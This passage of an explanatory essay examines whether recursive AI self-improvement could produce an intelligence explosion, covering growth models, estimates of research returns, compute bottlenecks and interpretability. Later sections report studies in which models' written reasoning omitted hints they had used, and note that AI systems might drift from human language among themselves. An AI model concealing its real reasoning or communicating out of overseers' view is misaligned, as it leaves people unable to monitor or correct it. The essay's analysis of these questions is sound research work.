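3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.

Conclusion: there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is reasonable. If people built the machine and it is a far better designer than they are, it can probably build something better than itself. Step 4 is less secure, because each improvement may make the next one harder, and Good gives no reason to think otherwise. Suppose each machine improves on its maker only half as much as its maker improved on the machine before. Improvements of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on could continue forever without adding up to more than 2. Yudkowsky therefore treats the intelligence explosion as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment",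 or how much more intelligence a mind gains by working to improve itself.

### A model of the loop

Economists have a simple model for this question. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose AI already does all the research, so that doubling *A* has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then

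*kA*^(λ−β),

where *k* is a constant. The return to research effort, λ, is 1 if twice the effort produces twice the progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate.

Growth accelerates if *r* = λ/β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The table is based on the assumptions that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

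| *r* | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15% higher | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | none | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 13% lower | 20 years |

At *r* = 1.2, *A* would become infinite after about 7.7 years, so the model must stop being realistic before then. At *r* = 0.8, progress still continues, but ten doublings, which improve the software a thousandfold, take 20 years instead of the six they take at *r* = 1.2. In this model, *r* affects how soon AI greatly surpasses people more than whether it ever does.

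*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that if improvements came in separate generations, growth could become infinite in a finite time only if the improvements added up to infinity and the generations shortened fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. If every generation takes at least a week, for example because a training run does, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are.

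A process can also meet both conditions and still be unremarkable for decades. In one example, the *n*th generation adds 1/*n* to *A* and takes 1/*n*^1.01 times as long as the first. If the first generation takes a year, *A* becomes infinite after about 100 years, but after 90 years it is growing only ten times as fast as at the start.

Faster growth in software also does not necessarily mean faster growth in intelligence. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how people measure it, since exponential growth looks steady on a logarithmic scale. The economists' model avoids this problem by measuring software by the computing power it saves, but it doesn't show how much intelligence each doubling adds.

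### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore doubled about 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, and this ratio is *r*.

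*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* compares this with earlier results by Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
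| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Nearly all the ranges include 1, so the estimates can't settle whether progress would accelerate or fade. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort on language models partly by counting papers about language, but language models also use ideas from other fields, such as computer vision, which contributed a way of connecting layers. If effort in those fields grew more slowly than effort in language research, the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

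Tadepalli also objects to the standard model because it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates AI's efficiency (how much research it does per unit of compute on tasks it can perform) from its capability (the share of research tasks it can perform).

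An intelligence explosion then requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for the tasks it can already do, but the tasks left to people still limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips must be shared among more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizons. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. If people now had to do half the work, three more doublings would leave them with about 3% of it. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the required 1, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

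Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For those points to produce the next doubling, they must make AI research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

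Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI did nothing for productivity then and had quadrupled it by 2026, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If productivity only doubled, each point added about 4%. Either way, the self-improvement loop was too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, although they think it has been getting stronger. They published this in September 2026, before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

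### Is compute for experiments a bottleneck?

The standard model leaves out experiments. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which requires chips as well as thought. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because the experiments would still have to run.

If extra thinking can replace experiments, for example because better researchers learn more from small ones, a shortage of chips only slows self-improvement. Otherwise, self-improvement stalls. To test this, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how much compute and labor four AI companies bought between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. In their simpler analysis, each 1% fall in the relative price of compute led companies to use about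 2.6% more compute per employee, which suggests that compute and labor can easily replace each other.

But research on bigger models may need bigger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments by how close they were in size to a company's largest models, they found that extra researchers could do almost nothing to make up for a lack of computing power. On that analysis, adding a million AI researchers without adding chips would achieve very little.

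The study can't show which analysis is right. It has only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this assumption effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, which could make the second result badly wrong.

Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which compute and labor can partly replace each other. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Increasing labor alone then has a third of the effect of increasing both, which cuts *r* for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. All their other estimates of *r* also fall below 1. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't account for this reduction, because his model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers.

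The newest evidence, by contrast, comes from METR, which saw no significant bottleneck in ideas, data or compute at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public report. A year without bottlenecks would also be too short to show that progress could keep accelerating.

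Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. The remaining parts then limit the gain, as they did when AlphaEvolve sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini. But companies can use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips, so a bottleneck may only delay self-improvement.

### Thorstad's objections

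In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. He considers it extraordinary to claim that AI would keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was many times more intelligent than any person, and thinks such a claim needs very strong evidence. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find.

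The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper illustrates this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Moore's law does show that ideas get harder to find, but Thorstad's argument requires the difficulty to grow faster than research effort. Transistor counts doubled about 20 times over the period, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. *r* for chips would be about 5 by the same method that gives 1.07 for AI software. Faster chips didn't cause an explosion because they didn't replace the people who design chips or the factories that make them.

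Thorstad makes a stronger case when he asks for evidence that growth would last. The estimates of *r* come from a few years in which software improved several hundredfold at most, and the people he is arguing against extrapolate them much further. He could make this argument and still accept that AI could speed up research for a few years.

### Weak and strong recursion

METR's report led to a debate about what kind of self-improvement loop has begun. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make better versions of it. Smiths used iron tools to make more and better iron, and railroads carried the rails for new railroads. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. No technology has done this yet. People don't do it either, since parents pass on knowledge to their children but don't design better brains for them.

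The loop at Anthropic is weak in this sense, however fast it runs, because people still choose most of the goals. There are also stages in between. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a September 2026 Chinese proposal to grade AI systems from Level 1 to Level 5 by how much of their own improvement they can direct.

Evidence on how close AI is to strong recursion is mixed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents tackled the research questions from unpublished papers on AI, and human researchers graded their attempts. The agents did well at engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. However, choosing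 the next step in a project may be much easier than running all of it.

Forecasts have changed quickly. In August 2025 METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts gave a median of 20%, and the forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. After METR's report in November, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that AI research at the company could be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

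These forecasts predict different events, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Some recent forecasts were also too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026.

Full automation might not cause an explosion, since *r* could still be below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the evidence on *r* is mixed but an explosion is plausible. It also cites Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate that AI is more likely than not to produce a century of technological progress within a decade.

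### More researchers or better ones?

Even a very fast intelligence explosion need not produce designs beyond human comprehension. In the standard model, the number of AI researchers grows explosively. Ho and Whitfill observe that most people imagine AI getting smarter, while in most of the models it becomes more numerous. They suggest that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

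Tadepalli's model does include capability, but he defines it as the share of research tasks that AI can do. An AI that could do all of them would match human researchers at every part of their work, but it might not be able to think in ways they can't. These models therefore describe the growth of a collective superintelligence, whose designs might be too long to study but need not be incomprehensible in principle.

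Such a collective might go on to build a different kind of mind, but estimates of *r* contain no information about whether it could.

Speed could still leave people far behind. Suppose people need a year to understand the ideas behind each doubling of *A*, and the first doubling also takes a year. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, so people keep up. If *r* is 1.2, AI completes ten doublings in 5.8 years, and people are about four doublings behind. Less than a year and a half later, AI completes its twentieth, and people are almost 13 behind.

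People would not yet understand those designs, but they could catch up in about 13 years if AI development stopped. They might not need to study every step, just as physics students learn relativity without first mastering all the theories it replaced. But if each new idea relied heavily on the one before, people couldn't skip much, and the latest designs might eventually take more than a lifetime to understand.

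### Systems that nobody wrote

AI developers have never fully understood the systems they make. They write a training program that adjusts billions of parameters until the network does well at its task. Someone who knows every line of that program can explain how it changes the parameters but not what the finished network does with them.

Researchers have fully explained some small networks. Neel Nanda and his colleagues (2023) studied one that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it represented each number as an angle and added numbers by combining rotations. They understood the network well enough to predict what would happen when they removed parts of it. Nobody has done this for a whole large language model, and some of its patterns may not match any existing human concept.

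People also use improvements to AI that they can't explain. In 2020 the Google researcher Noam Shazeer tested several new versions of one component of language models. Some worked better than the usual one, and he wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Developers widely adopted them. A person had proposed these versions and anyone could read their equations, but nobody knew why they helped.

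Self-improvement could make designs that no one understands much more common. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up first in areas where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. If a system can measure whether a change makes training faster, it can keep the change without anyone knowing why it works. Search programs produced the evolved circuit and the gravitational-wave detectors in the same way.

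### Can researchers follow what AI proposes?

So far, people can generally follow AI's research ideas. More than 100 specialists in language processing took part in a study by Si and colleagues (2025) that compared research ideas from AI and from people, and they rated the AI's ideas highly. The researchers in the study that Salvaggio describes understood the agents' work well enough to see where it had gone wrong. But neither study tested ideas that were clearly beyond what human researchers could produce, and people can spot mistakes more easily in work that is worse than their own.

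Code is harder to keep up with, mainly because there is so much of it. Engineers at Anthropic now add far more each day than anyone could review line by line. They may not need to review every line if they understand how the parts fit together and can test each one. But there appears to be no public evidence about how often they understand the changes that Claude makes to its successors' training.

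Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to report how fast algorithms are improving, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes to new advances. This data wouldn't show whether a company's staff could explain the advances. One useful test would be to ask researchers to predict what would happen if they removed or altered an AI-designed change, then run the experiment.

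### Does AI's written reasoning stay readable?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people another way to follow their work. Models learn to do this partly through reinforcement learning, which can reward correct answers whether or not anyone can read the reasoning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek saw the effect in January 2025. Its model R1-Zero, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, mixed languages in its reasoning, which was often hard to read. DeepSeek then rewarded a later version for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly worsened its performance.

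Readable reasoning can also leave out what led a model to its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually have been wrong about why the model gave its answer.

Both results come from models that are now far out of date, and they don't establish whether reasoning becomes less readable as AI improves, but they show that developers can influence how readable it is. Systems that improved themselves might also drift away from human language when they communicate with each other, as AI agents trained to cooperate sometimes do.

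### AI that explains AI

Better AI could also make AI easier to understand. Claude helped shorten its own proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a small fraction of its original length within days, and AI could similarly simplify training code or study the inside of a network. Nanda and his colleagues needed a lot of skilled work to explain a tiny network. Millions of AIs could try the same on a large one, testing each explanation by changing part of the network and checking the result.

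People would not have to trust such an explanation completely, because they could use it to make their own predictions and check them. But the tests would cover only the situations people thought to try. People would also be short of time to study explanations, as Tao expects them to be with proofs.

Companies would also have to use compute for explanations that could have gone to making AI more capable. In a race, the companies that waited for people to understand each change might fall behind. Tadepalli's model gives some idea of how much this could slow progress. People have to do the work of understanding themselves, so if they had to understand each change before it was made, some of the research would always need them, and progress could not keep accelerating however efficient the rest became.

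Suppose people had to understand each change, and this took 10% of the research work. If the other 90% could not make up for a shortage of human understanding at all, research could go at most ten times as fast as it would without AI. With the partial substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the limit would be about 370 times. Either limit allows much faster progress than today's, so people could insist on understanding each change and still benefit greatly from AI's help.
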